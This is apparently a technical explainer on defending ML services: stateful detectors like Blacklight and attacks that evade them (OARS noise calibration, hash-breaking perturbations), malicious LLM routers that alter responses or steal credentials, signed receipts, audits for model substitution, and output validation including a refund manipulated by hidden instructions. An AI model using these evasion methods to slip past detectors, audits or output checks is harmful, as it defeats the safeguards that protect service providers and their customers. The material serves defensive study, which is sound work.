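The comparison puts the older detector at a disadvantage, since it clears its history after each alarm on the assumption that the attacker has just lost an account. Blacklight detected every attack in tests on four kinds of images, usually within seven queries, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. If the provider cleared Blacklight's history once a day, an attacker who paused at every rejection until the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

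Li, Shan and colleagues expected attacks to use fewer queries in future, so they simulated shorter attacks by keeping an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected at least 89 percent of the runs of every attack. With 10 left, it detected between 31 and 100 percent, depending on the attack. An attack that uses 20 queries falls between these two cases, even if the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection.

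### An attack that learns from rejections

An attacker learns from every rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) introduces an adaptive attack that uses this information, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS).

The attacker first measures how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. Typically, the attacker adds random noise to a picture, sends 20 noisy copies and counts the rejections. If the service rejects too many, the attacker adds more noise, and otherwise less. Ten rounds of halving the search range give roughly the smallest amount of noise that avoids too many rejections. The attacker then runs an ordinary search with noise of that size and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. Similar adjustments set the size of each step and how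 finely the attack searches for the decision boundary.

The table shows success rates against Blacklight. None of the ordinary attacks succeeded on either set of images.

| Attack | Ordinary attack | OARS, small colour pictures | OARS, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Square | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% | 50% |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% | 93% |
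| Boundary | 0% | 98% | 38% |

Query blinding had done much worse, with a success rate of at most 33 percent. It alters queries without accounting for the detector's limit, so it often disrupts the search more than necessary.

The detector made attacks only slightly more expensive. On small pictures, NES needed about 1,540 queries instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on photographs.

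Feng and colleagues also attacked a stateful detector for malware on industrial devices, and OARS raised the success rate of NES from 10 to 97 percent. On film reviews, Blacklight completely stopped an attack that swaps words for synonyms. A preliminary version of OARS for text succeeded 78 percent of the time, but it changed 20 percent of the words on average, and a human reader might well notice that.

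A provider could try to hide its rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues doubt that this would help for long, because an attacker can study the pattern of answers. Random labels could also hurt honest users, who might send the same picture twice and get two different labels.

### Honest requests that look alike

A stricter threshold catches more careful attackers, but it also flags more honest users. Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight so that about 15 matching hashes, instead of 25, were enough to flag a picture. The false positive rate on about a million pictures rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. For a service with a million honest requests a day, that means 9,000 false alarms a day instead of 2,000. Every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda,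 Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of fingerprinting methods.

These false positive rates come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures, but a security camera sends frame after frame of the same car park. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on this kind of traffic, using 100 sequences of each type and 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged when set up for photographs. The last column shows results for the paper's own detector.

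| Sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With standard settings, the Blacklight detector raised too many false alarms to be usable for a security camera. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed 59 of the 100 attacks.

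Payments would probably cause similar problems, although none of these tests used them. A subscription business may charge thousands of customers the same amount on the same day, and a buyer who mistypes a security code will send almost the same order again. Exact repeats, such as an order that a shop resends after a lost connection, are easier to handle because the provider can return the stored answer, and an attacker learns nothing new from it.

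### Looking for drifting scores

Lee and colleagues avoided most of these false alarms by adding a second test. Their detector first collects similar requests, using a looser standard than Blacklight's. When it has at least 15, it checks how the model's confidence in the first request's label changes over the series. The provider can do this even if it returns only labels to customers.

The check is a standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, which computes

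*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) · Σ *ρ*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of requests and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between scores that are *k* requests apart. The sum covers a chosen range of *k*. *Q* is large when earlier scores help to predict later ones, as they do when an attacker gradually pushes the score down. In the camera frames, the scores moved up and down without a trend. But scores from a camera filming at dusk might drift without any attack and set off a false alarm.

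The results were less clear-cut when the researchers mixed attacks into a long stream of legitimate photographs and camera frames. Their detector wrongly flagged about 6 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 42 percent for Blacklight. The detector took about 45 queries to identify an attack on photographs and 20 to identify one on small pictures, so the shortest attacks might still finish before they are detected.

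OARS never succeeded against the first stage of this detector within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues probably tested much weaker versions of the attacks than Feng and colleagues did. Their versions needed at least 20,000 queries even without a defence. In the same experiment, they also failed completely against Blacklight on small pictures, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent for the same two attacks. The experiment also didn't include an attack aimed at the drift test. An attacker might be able to disguise the drift by mixing in requests meant only to move the score back up.

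### Newer detectors and attacks

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the shape of the whole series. Its detector links each request to the most similar earlier one. An attack forms a tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one point, moves forward and tries again, while legitimate requests stay scattered. In the paper's tests, the adaptive attack OARS succeeded 4 percent of the time against this detector, compared with 78 percent against Blacklight, and the detector's false positive rate was 0.04 percent. The tests also used query blinding, another kind of adaptive attack. Both kinds predate the detector, so neither was designed to disguise the tree.

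Unlike OARS, two attacks from 2026 get past Blacklight without first measuring its limits. Lee and colleagues change one randomly chosen value in every block of 20 by a full rounding step. Almost every sequence of values that Blacklight hashes then contains a changed value, so few hashes match. They show that this works but give no success rate. Liu and colleagues add randomness to their label-only attack so that its queries stop producing matching fingerprints, and report that it then evades Blacklight. Blacklight caught at least 95 percent of the runs of competing attacks.

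Attackers can therefore now evade Blacklight, which looked almost unbeatable in 2020. The two newer detectors have good results, but mostly against attacks designed for older ones, and Carlini and Wagner's study of single-prediction detectors is a reason to be cautious about such results. Shorter attacks are a separate problem for all of these detectors, because each needs to see part of a series of requests before it can recognise an attack.

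### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A rate limit is simpler than any of these detectors because it only counts requests. At one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week. An attacker with ten accounts needs less than 17 hours, and one with a hundred needs 1 hour and 40 minutes.

A limit of one query a minute would also restrict an honest shop to 1,440 orders a day, so most commercial limits have to be looser. According to Chen, Carlini and Wagner, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes.

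Splitting an attack over several accounts also defeats a detector that keeps a separate history for each one. Feng and colleagues describe a test for whether a service keeps separate histories. The attacker sends the same picture from one account until the service reacts, then sends it once from a second account. If the service reacts immediately, the accounts share a history. Against the 2019 detector, which keeps separate histories, ordinary attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts, including the extra one used for the test. The fastest attack took 67 queries.

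A shared history such as Blacklight's closes this gap, but it can also match requests from unrelated customers. For example, two shops might upload the same manufacturer's photograph of a camera.

In fraud scoring, the thief has no account with the provider, because the orders arrive through shops. A provider that kept a separate history for each shop would lose track of the search whenever the thief moved to another one. Grouping requests by card, device or delivery address would work better. The thief can change these too, but doing so takes some money or effort.

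### Queries that the model itself flags

Even without a stateful detector, a search may attract attention because the model labels many of its queries as bad. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call these flagged queries. For a thief, a flagged query is an order that the service labels "fraud", which might lead the bank to block the card. The researchers propose measuring the cost of an attack as

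cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

In the existing label-only attacks that were measured, between 50 and 84 percent of queries were flagged. Much of this comes from halving, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the range that contains the decision boundary. Suppose the thief divides the line between an order that passes and the original order, which is labeled "fraud", into 1,000 steps. Halving finds the boundary in about ten queries, and the service flags about five of them. The thief could instead start at the passing order and move one step at a time until the label changes. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move about 32 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then return to the last passing point and move one step at a time. This needs at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

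Debenedetti and colleagues tried the step-by-step approach on a commercial detector of indecent images. The changes to the images were noticeable but did not hide what the images showed.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthier version | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column assumes a rule like Meta's at the time, which restricted an account for one day after seven violations, and assumes that the attacker then switches accounts. Under the cost formula, the stealthier version is cheaper if being flagged costs more than about 0.9 times as much as sending a query. But for some other types of attack, reducing the number of flagged queries multiplied the total number of queries by 350 or more.

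Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against stateful detectors. Monitoring for flagged requests and for near-duplicates should work well together, because an attacker who moves in tiny steps to avoid being flagged sends even more near-duplicates.

### Attacks that leave no series

Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their approach can't detect a transfer attack prepared entirely offline. A shared history doesn't help, because it contains nothing to compare the request with, and no query is flagged unless the attack fails.

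An attacker who trains a copy of a model on the provider's answers sends a series of requests, but these can be quite different from one another, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates may miss them. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker copying a filter also needs examples of bad content, which the filter will flag.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining stateful detection with a form of adversarial training that uses examples made on several other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 74 to 14 percent, but it also raised the model's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

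Some attackers do not need to search. If any misclassified picture will do, an attacker can send unrelated pictures until the model makes an ordinary mistake. This takes about 13 tries on average with a model that is right 92 percent of the time. Similarly, a thief with several stolen cards can place a different order with each one and keep whatever gets through.

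## Verifying where a response came from and that it is unaltered

The detectors described so far look for attacks on a model's input, so they would miss a fraud score that someone changed from 0.82 to 0.08 on its way to the shop. An origin check is meant to catch such changes.

A complete origin check would establish that a particular model produced the response from a given input under given settings, and that nobody has changed the response since. For a fraud model, the settings include the threshold for the label "fraud". For a language model, they include the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. A signature can reveal changes to a response after the provider has signed it, but identifying the model that produced it takes other methods.

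### Where encryption ends

An encrypted web connection protects data as it travels between two computers. If a shop connects directly to its fraud-scoring provider, nobody in between can read or change the reply without breaking the encryption. But many users of language models connect through a router, also called a relay, which forwards their requests to one or more model providers. Some use a router because it is cheaper, and others because the provider does not serve their country.

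*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read every request and response. It can also rewrite a response while both connections remain secure, and the customer can't tell. A shop that buys fraud scores through a payment platform is in the same position.

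Some routers do abuse this access. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. Two attacked only under certain conditions to evade detection.

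A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), sent harmless requests for code and setup instructions to relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, while many of the routers in the earlier study came from public communities and online marketplaces. The later requests also contained no passwords and never led to a command being run, so the study would have missed a relay that attacked only in those situations.

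Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned tool calls even though the customer had turned tools off. The cause might have been the relay, the model or a faulty format conversion.

Altered responses are especially dangerous when a program acts on them automatically. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with 400 malicious changes of the kind a router could make. Without added safeguards, the agents blocked none of them. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model helped only partly.

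### A signed receipt, step by step

If the provider signs its response, a router can still read it but can't change it unnoticed. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a signed receipt for services that exchange data in JSON, the format of the fraud-scoring reply shown earlier. For the camera order, it would work like this:

1. The shop sends the order with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and marks the receipt as required.
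2. The provider rewrites the order in a standard form, so that differences such as "900" and "900.0" do not matter. It then hashes the order together with the nonce.
3. The model scores the order. The provider puts the reply into standard form and hashes that too.
4. The provider signs the hashes and the nonce with its private key, which nobody else has. It can also include the time of issue and an expiry time.
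5. The shop hashes its own copy of the order and the reply it received. It accepts the reply if both hashes match the receipt, the nonce is the one it sent, the receipt has not expired, and the provider's public key confirms the signature.

If an attacker changes 0.82 to 0.08 after step 4, the shop's hash of the reply no longer matches the hash in the receipt. If the attacker also replaces the hash in the receipt, the signature check fails.

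The nonce shows that the provider signed the receipt after the shop sent the order, but it does not establish the exact time, which depends on the provider's clock.

Honest intermediaries sometimes add fields to a request, such as a tracking number. Guan therefore lets the customer choose which fields the request hash covers. If the customer lists the fields to protect, the hash also covers which of them were missing from the request, so an intermediary can't add a missing one without detection.

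Verifying a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of response, in 100 runs on a single computer with a simulated model. These figures do not include network delays.

### What the receipt has to cover

Signing only the score would leave several ways to cheat.

| Missing from the receipt | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The order | An attacker attaches the signed score of an honest $40 order to the $900 order |
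| The nonce | An attacker reuses an old receipt for an identical order |
| The model version | A router sends the order to a retired model that the thief knows how to fool |
| The settings | An employee raises the threshold for "fraud" from 0.5 to 0.9, and the shop has no record of it |

Including a hash of the order in the receipt also lets the shop detect changes made before the model received the order. If an intruder has reduced the $900 order to $9, the shop's hash of the original order will not match the one in the receipt.

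For identical requests, five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) than the official service did. The relays may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently. A hash of the request the provider received would show whether anyone had added text.

Guan's receipt covers the model version and settings only if they appear in the request or the reply. The fraud-scoring reply includes "2026-11" as its model version, so the signature would cover that, but the provider would have to add the threshold, which the reply does not include. Even then, the signature would prove only that the provider stated these details, which could be false.

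### Signatures that come too late or go missing

A signature protects a reply only from changes made after signing. Suppose an intruder on the provider's network changes 0.82 to 0.08 before the reply reaches the server that signs it. The server hashes and signs the false reply, and the shop's checks all succeed. The provider can reduce this risk by having as few programs as possible handle the reply between the model and the signing step.

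A router could also replace the provider's signature with its own, which would be genuine but from the wrong party. The shop therefore has to know in advance whose signature to expect, and must reject unsigned replies. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends fetching the provider's public key directly from the provider, or including it in the software the customer installs, because a key that arrives through the router could be the router's own.

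Signature checks can also reject legitimate responses, because many routers reformat them. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues sign a reduced version that contains only the parts that determine what an agent does, such as a command's name and arguments. In a test on a widely used open-source router, the customer's software rejected every altered response and no legitimate ones. Their method added 0.0167 percent to the response time, or less than 2 milliseconds for a ten-second response. But a router could still change the explanation that a person reads, unless the customer also uses the optional encryption of the whole message.

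Guan has a different solution for intermediaries with a legitimate reason to change a response. For example, a payment platform that converts a score of 0.82 to 82 would sign a second receipt containing the hashes of both versions. The shop could then see that the platform had changed the provider's response and taken responsibility for the change, but it would still have to trust the platform to convert the score correctly.

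These are proposals with working prototypes. According to Liu, Shou and colleagues, no provider enforced cryptographic protection of responses all the way from the model to the customer as of April 2026.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A receipt protects one response. A tamper-evident log can protect the record of many, for example when a shop and a provider later disagree about a score. One simple design links the entries in a chain:

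*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ receipt *n*)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*ₙ is the chain's value after *n* receipts. If someone changes or deletes receipt 500, every value from *h*₅₀₀ onwards changes. Anyone who saved a later value can detect this by recalculating the chain. Guan uses a similar chain for responses that arrive in pieces, so a customer can tell whether a piece is missing or out of order.

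The owner of a log could rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, so outsiders need to keep copies of the chain's values. If the provider publishes its latest value every evening, the receipts behind Tuesday's value must have existed by Tuesday evening. This gives evidence of time that does not depend only on the provider's clock. ("Output validation policies: thresholds, responses and published rules" covers legal duties to keep records.)

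Public logs usually arrange hashes in a tree, which makes it quick to prove that an entry is in the log and that a newer version still contains everything in an older one. Xie and colleagues use such a log to record which software a router runs. They note that a single customer can't tell whether the log's operator is showing other customers a different version. To detect this, outside observers have to compare the versions they have received.

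A log has the same weakness as a late signature. If the shop logs replies as they arrive from a router, and the router has altered one, the log records the altered version. Xie and colleagues report that the study of 428 routers found that such a log could be evaded, as could the other customer-side defences it tested.

### Four ways to check which model answered

A provider's signature does not prevent model substitution, in which the provider secretly uses a cheaper model. The four main ways to check for substitution provide different kinds of evidence.

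| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | A group of answers differs from those of the stated model | Many queries, plus reference answers | The source of the reference answers |
| Recomputation | An answer fits the stated model, input and settings, allowing for rounding | Running the model again, at least for a sample | Whoever recomputes the answer and supplies the model |
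| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran without interference | In tests, a slowdown of 3 to 16 percent | The chip's maker and whoever inspected the program |
| Cryptographic proof | The answer follows from the stated model and input | High for large language models | Whoever confirmed that the stated model is the right one |

### Statistical audits

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the audit as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They also released a million answers from five models. Later studies still use their test.

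A simple version asks one yes-or-no question many times. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and a cheaper substitute 60 percent. The distance between two sets of answers is

distance = *S*(genuine, genuine) + *S*(service, service) − 2 · *S*(genuine, service)

where *S* is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If the service always uses the substitute, the distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To find out whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new groups and measures the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large, the auditor concludes that the models differ. For longer answers, the auditor can count matching tokens at each position.

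The substitute is harder to detect with this test when it produces only some of the answers. If the service in this example uses it for one answer in five instead of all of them, the distance falls by a factor of 25, from 0.18 to 0.0072.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same weakness in practice. They mixed answers from a large model with answers from a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, about as often as it would for an honest service. On smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20 percent of the time even when every answer came from the copy.

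Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell the original models from quantized copies. Across eight copies and four kinds of classifier, accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell apart models from different families with about 98 percent accuracy.

Complete substitution is much easier to detect. For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built three honest services and three that substituted another model for every answer. The table compares Gao and colleagues' test with fingerprinting, which involves sending selected questions and matching the answers to known models.

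| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 96% | 3% | 5% |
| Equality test | 88% | 5% | 19% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested three unofficial resellers, each offering eight models. Of the 24 reseller-model combinations, 11 failed fingerprinting. If the resellers had served the models they advertised, the 3 percent false positive rate would be expected to produce fewer than one failure. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This is good evidence that at least some resellers substituted models, although a match does not prove which model was running.

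Wu and colleagues audited newer models with 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times. To estimate how much substitution they could detect, they ran 1,000 simulations for each case, mixing real answers from the official models with real answers from the substitutes. The table shows how often the audit raised an alarm.

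| Stated model | Substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had selected the questions using the same substitutes. With no substitution, the audit raised no alarms.

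On real services, the audit flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag, so one clean audit is weak evidence about the answers a relay will give a month later.

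A flag can also have an innocent cause. The 2026 paper on *API-TAIL*, a method for detecting small shares of substitution, notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, hidden instructions and software, often without documenting them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged 78 percent of cases with a different model and only 8 percent with a slightly different temperature, but it flagged 61 percent of cases where the same model used a different level of reasoning effort. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on which settings the provider promised.

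Finally, a dishonest provider can try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can make their questions harder to recognise by using new ones that resemble ordinary requests.

### Recomputing the answer

An auditor who has the model can run it on the same input and compare the results. An exact comparison would often fail even for an honest provider, because computers round numbers as they calculate and different machines may add them in a different order. For example, if each sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 and then adding 100 gives 101. Cai and colleagues compared two models on commercial services with copies on their own machines, using settings meant to remove randomness. Across 100 queries, the answers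 never matched exactly.

*DiFR* (2025) measures how far the provider's answer departs from the auditor's calculation and tests whether harmless numerical noise could explain the difference. The provider and auditor first agree on the model, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, which is a starting number that makes the model's random choices repeatable.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal calculations. An auditor can then repeat the calculations and compare the results with the record. The method tolerates small numerical differences that would completely change an ordinary hash. In tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false positives. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a thousand-token answer.

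Checking an answer can be much faster than producing it, because the auditor has the whole text and does not need to generate it one token at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers owned by many different people, used TOPLOC to check work up to 100 times faster than those computers produced it. The project could reduce the computation further by checking a random sample and penalising anyone it caught. If an auditor reliably checks 5 percent of answers, a provider that substitutes 100 of them escapes detection with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

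The main limitation is access to the model. Anyone with enough computing power can recompute the answers of an open model, but a customer of GPT-6 or a private fraud service can't. An independent auditor could if the provider shared the model. To recompute a fraud score, the auditor would also need the other data the provider used at the time, such as how often the email address had appeared at other shops.

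### Trusted hardware

Some processors have an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware hashes a program when it starts in the enclave and signs the hash. A customer can then compare this hash with that of a program that someone has inspected.

Xie and colleagues used an enclave to stop routers from altering responses. Their design, AEGIS, puts only the part of the router that handles readable messages inside the enclave, and the customer's software checks the enclave before sending anything. The researchers tried four kinds of router attack that had each worked on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same software outside an enclave. For a 4-megabyte request, the delay rose to 183 milliseconds.

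The protected part of AEGIS has only 851 lines of code, so people can realistically inspect it. But AEGIS assumes the provider is honest. It shows that the router passed on the provider's answer unchanged, without showing which model produced it.

To show that, the provider has to run the model itself on trusted hardware. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows a small language model on a single Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, total output fell by 15 percent and the wait for the first token rose by 9 percent. With 64 requests at once, output fell by 3 percent and the wait rose by 16 percent, so users of a busy service would mostly notice the longer wait.

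Customers still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves. Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is safe, so it would not reveal that an attacker had poisoned the fraud model before the provider approved it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove mathematically that it calculated an answer correctly. It first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each answer, it proves that those parameters and the given input lead to that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting the provider's computers.

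In principle, this is the strongest of the four methods, and it would suit private models whose outputs customers cannot recompute. However, Cai and colleagues report substantial overhead for large language models. A simple fraud model needs far fewer calculations, so proofs may be practical for it sooner. Someone would still have to confirm that the committed parameters belong to the advertised model, because a provider could commit to a cheaper model and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

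### Correct origin, wrong answer

An answer can pass all these checks and still be wrong, as with the thief's crafted order. Guan states that a receipt does not prove an answer is factually true.

Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service. About one in six answers would therefore have been wrong even with a perfectly verified origin. Through the three resellers, what was supposedly the same model got only about 37 percent right.

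The comparison is also a good reason to check where a response came from, since published tests of a model are informative only if that model is the one answering. A hospital that chose the model for its 84 percent accuracy would be relying on a figure that did not apply to the service it was using.

A valid receipt also helps the shop find out what went wrong when a payment turns out to be fraudulent, because it rules out tampering after the provider signed the score. But labeling such scores "verified" on staff screens may lead staff to trust them too much. The label "received unaltered from the provider" would be more accurate.

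## Checking the outputs of language models

A language model can return almost any text, so programmers can't list every acceptable reply in advance, as they can for a fraud model that returns a number and one of two labels. Many products also let the language model propose actions, such as a refund or a database query. The text itself can do damage if a browser, a database or a command line runs part of it as code.

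The detectors for numerical predictions compare confidence scores across a few fixed classes. Free text has no such classes, so operators of language models use other checks. Schema validation, encoding and comparison with trusted records follow fixed rules. A trained output classifier or a second model acting as a judge can handle questions that fixed rules do not cover, but both make mistakes.

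### The weakness entry CWE-1426

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable. Its entry *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that use a generative model whose output nobody can directly control, and that do too little to check that the output fits "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". According to MITRE, developers often make this mistake because they overestimate the protection from input filters and the model's training.

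A working group wrote the entry in mid-2024, and MITRE still discourages analysts from using it to classify vulnerabilities. Many of these flaws have an older and more specific cause. MITRE recommends CWE-94 (code injection) for products that run model output as code, and CWE-116 for products that fail to encode the output. This guidance may be why *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in GCVE's vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities under the entry. One of them, published in November 2025, let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

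OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes much the same weakness. Users can influence a model's output through their prompts, so passing the output unchecked to another system gives them indirect access to that system.

### Schema validation

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's assistant that a 40 euro order arrived damaged. The assistant returns this reply, which the shop's software will use to make a payment:

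```json
{
  "order_id": "A-2093",
  "action": "refund",
  "amount": 400.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reason": "damaged_item"
}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must have and the values they may take. The shop's schema requires all five fields, an amount between 0 and 500, the currency "EUR", and an action and a reason from short lists. The reply passes because it meets every requirement, even though the refund is ten times the price of the order.

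Many services enforce a schema while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe it in *JSONSchemaBench* as the dominant way to produce structured output. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. The software rules out tokens that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. For example, if the schema allows only "EUR" in the currency field, the model can't write any other value there.

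OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, promises that a reply will not omit a required field or contain a value outside a permitted list. It makes exceptions for cases where the model refuses to answer for safety reasons or the reply is cut off by a length limit. So the shop's software still needs to confirm that it has a complete reply before it looks for an amount.

Enforcing a schema improves format much more than correctness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of whether models called the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

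*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from documents into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid output 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of its values were correct. The highest accuracy of any model was 83.0 percent on ordinary text, 67.2 percent on scanned documents and 23.7 percent on recorded meetings, even though the researchers supplied the scans and recordings as text.

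These figures probably overstate how often an error would matter, because Singh and colleagues counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American" and also marked down correct lists in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9 percent. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) is somewhat less strict because it ignores differences in capitals and punctuation.

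The shop could set the schema's maximum to 40 for this one reply, but its software would first have to look up the order, which amounts to a check against trusted records.

### Encoding text before display or execution

Suppose the assistant also writes a message that the shop displays on its website. Web pages mix text with instructions for the browser, and the character "<" marks the start of an instruction. If the message contains a script, the customer's browser may run it with access to the customer's account.

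Encoding prevents this by replacing special characters with harmless codes. It turns "<" into "&amp;lt;", which the browser displays as "<". The customer might see some odd text, but the script doesn't run.

MITRE gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that validated user input but not the model's output, so the output could run scripts in the browser. MITRE notes that many such vulnerabilities are ordinary injection attacks in which the harmful text comes from a model instead of directly from the attacker.

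The right encoding depends on where the text is going. Encoding for a web page does not protect a database, where an apostrophe in a name like O'Brien can end a piece of text early and cause the rest to be treated as a command. The usual fix is to send the text to the database separately from the command.

Encoding doesn't help when the output is meant to run, as with code from a programming assistant. MITRE recommends running such output in an environment with few privileges. For example, the shop could give its assistant a database account that can read orders but not change them. Encoding also has no effect on the refund, because 400 contains no special characters.

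### Comparing a reply with trusted records

The shop can catch the wrong refund with one line of ordinary code:

refund ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

A language model proposes a refund of 400 euros, but the order record shows that the customer paid 40 euros and has had nothing back. The software holds the refund because it is more than the amount paid minus any earlier refunds. This rule works whether the model added a zero by mistake or followed instructions hidden in the customer's message.

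The amount paid has to come from the shop's own database. If the software took it from the assistant's reply, a model that had misread the price as 400 euros would supply the same wrong number twice, and the refund would pass.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested checks like this on a simulated airline help desk. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if its written policy forbade it. In 78 percent of the tasks that the agent, GPT-4o mini, failed, the database ended up wrong with no error message. The researchers then added four rules in ordinary code that compared each proposed change with the database before it took effect. One rule blocked cancellations of tickets that did not qualify.

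The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the improvement was nearly the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. The cancellation rule accounted for almost all of the improvement and was right every time it blocked something. Another rule was right only 5 percent of the time, so a shop should test each rule separately. With a stronger agent, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The rules added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own policy.

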